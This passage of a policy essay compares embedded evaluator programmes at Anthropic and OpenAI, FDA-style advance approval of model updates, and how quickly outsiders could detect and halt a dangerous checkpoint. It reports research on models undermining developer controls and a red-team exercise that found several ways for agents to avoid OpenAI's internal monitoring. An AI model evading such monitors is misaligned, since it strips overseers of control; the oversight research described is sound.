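| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
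| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints and training records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Veto over findings | No | Not for being unfavourable | None, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Any non-public information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) aims to find out whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

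Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce's staff can study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they can't publish what they learn about it. The public will therefore hear only about the released models, even if the internal one worries Transluce more. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

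Apollo also faces limits on its conversations with OpenAI staff. It may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots", and that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

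Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems right. Goodfire's findings could still make models safer, but an evaluator that reports mainly to the lab's own researchers does a different job from one that reports to the public.

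Independence is easier to judge when money is involved. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Besides METR, Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, which is a less obvious choice because it also sells services built on Claude. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives the others.

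An evaluator's right to publish is less useful if the lab can remove the evidence. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. That is a real protection, but Anthropic still redacted most of METR's best evidence on how fast AI was speeding up research, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers catch up. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

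There is good evidence that inside access finds things that tests before release miss. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two researchers tried to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

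Even with unlimited access, evaluators wouldn't know what to conclude. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is not yet good enough to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score may only mean that training taught the model to pass the test. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself made public where possible, so that others can argue about it and standards can develop, though redactions make that harder.

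No regulator currently takes part in these arrangements. A government that wanted its own resident examiners would struggle to hire enough of them, since six at each of seven labs would be 42 people, more than the whole evaluation unit of the European AI Office. The government could instead approve private evaluators and give them a legal right of entry. This would also deal with the main weakness of the present system, which is that the lab decides who comes in, what they see and how long they stay.

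### Approving changes in advance

Drug and device regulators have faced a version of the point-release problem. Makers of software that detects disease can improve it by training it on new data, but a significant change to an approved medical device normally needs a new application. The FDA therefore lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the agency approves the plan, the company can later make the planned changes without applying again.

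An early example is Caption Guidance, AI software that guides medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and its maker used such a plan to cover future modifications. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

Under the guidance, the company's plan should have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the company intends to make, such as retraining the software to work with another manufacturer's scanner. The second is a protocol that covers the data the company will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version has to pass, and how it will deliver the update to users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The changes should keep the device within its intended use. If a new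 version fails the tests in the protocol, the company can't release it under the plan.

A plan for a frontier model would have to start from a version that the regulator had fully reviewed. It could allow further reinforcement learning on programming tasks, for instance, but require a new review for a new base model, for tools that let the model act in new ways, or for the removal of a safeguard. It would also need:

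- a ceiling on dangerous abilities, measured from the last fully reviewed model so that small gains can't add up unnoticed;
- the tests for each version, with pass marks, and a statement of who runs them and on which checkpoint;
- limits on internal use before a version has passed;
- a way to return to the previous version, and a date on which the plan expires.

Suppose a regulator had reviewed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then required a new review only when a model scored more than five points above its developer's last reviewed model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By a rough calculation, only three of the next eleven top models would have needed a full review: GPT-5.3 Codex among OpenAI's six, and Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 among Anthropic's five. With a limit of three points, OpenAI alone would have needed three reviews.

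An update released without a new name, like that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, would count towards the limit like any other. But GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen a tenth of a point short of triggering a review, a gap well within the index's margin of error. A general index is also a poor guide to danger, so a real plan would need separate ceilings for hacking, biology and the ability to act without human control.

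The regulator would do most of its work at the start, when it judged the plan, and could then check a sample of the lab's later test results. This suits a lab that issues a point release every two months. But it requires good tests and officials who can tell when a plan is so broad that it permits almost anything.

The comparison with medical devices fails because frontier models have no single intended use. A heart-scanning program does one job, and doctors can measure how well it does it, but people use a frontier model for almost everything, and nobody can list in advance what it might learn from further training. Training a model to write better code may also make it better at breaking into computers. Regulators can't approve the first and rule out the second by describing them differently in a plan, so the lab would have to test for hacking ability after every substantial change, including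 changes that had nothing to do with security. If the tests missed a new ability, the lab could release the model under the approved plan sooner than it could have with a full review.

### How soon anyone would notice, and who could act

Suppose a checkpoint that a lab's staff are already using becomes able to break into well-defended networks.

| Design | When someone outside the lab's team might find out | Who could stop the work |
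|---|---|---|
| Tests by compute, capability or time | Up to six months later on a six-month schedule; within days if outsiders test every checkpoint | The lab, unless a law gives someone else the power |
| Periodic reports | Up to four months later, if reports are quarterly and take a month to write | The lab; a state can fine it for breaking the reporting rules |
| Company regulation | At the next report, or at once if the lab discloses the gain | Depends on the powers in the law |
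| Evaluators inside the lab | Within days or weeks, if they have access to that checkpoint | The lab |
| Advance approval | When the lab tests the change, normally before release | The regulator, if the change goes beyond the plan |

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it, so a quarterly report would often have arrived after the announcement. An evaluator with employee-like access could have seen the model in its first week, as long as the agreement covered it and somebody ran the right test.

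Evaluators inside the lab would probably be the first to notice a problem, but they have no power to act on what they find. An advance plan modelled on the FDA's would give a regulator a veto, but that veto would come too late for a model in internal use unless the plan also restricted that use. Today the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model that is on the market, but it is unclear what powers it has before a model reaches the market. California and New York can fine a lab that hides a risk or breaks its own published framework, but a lab that reports the risk honestly can keep using the model.

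Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners report to an agency that can order the bank to stop, but METR's staff can only tell Anthropic and the public that Anthropic should stop. A law could connect evaluators to an agency with that power by letting them ask it for a short halt to one model's use. The halt would end automatically after, say, ten days unless the agency confirmed it. Some halts would be mistakes, since evaluators have no settled way to measure the risks that matter most, and each would take up part of a lab's two-month cycle.
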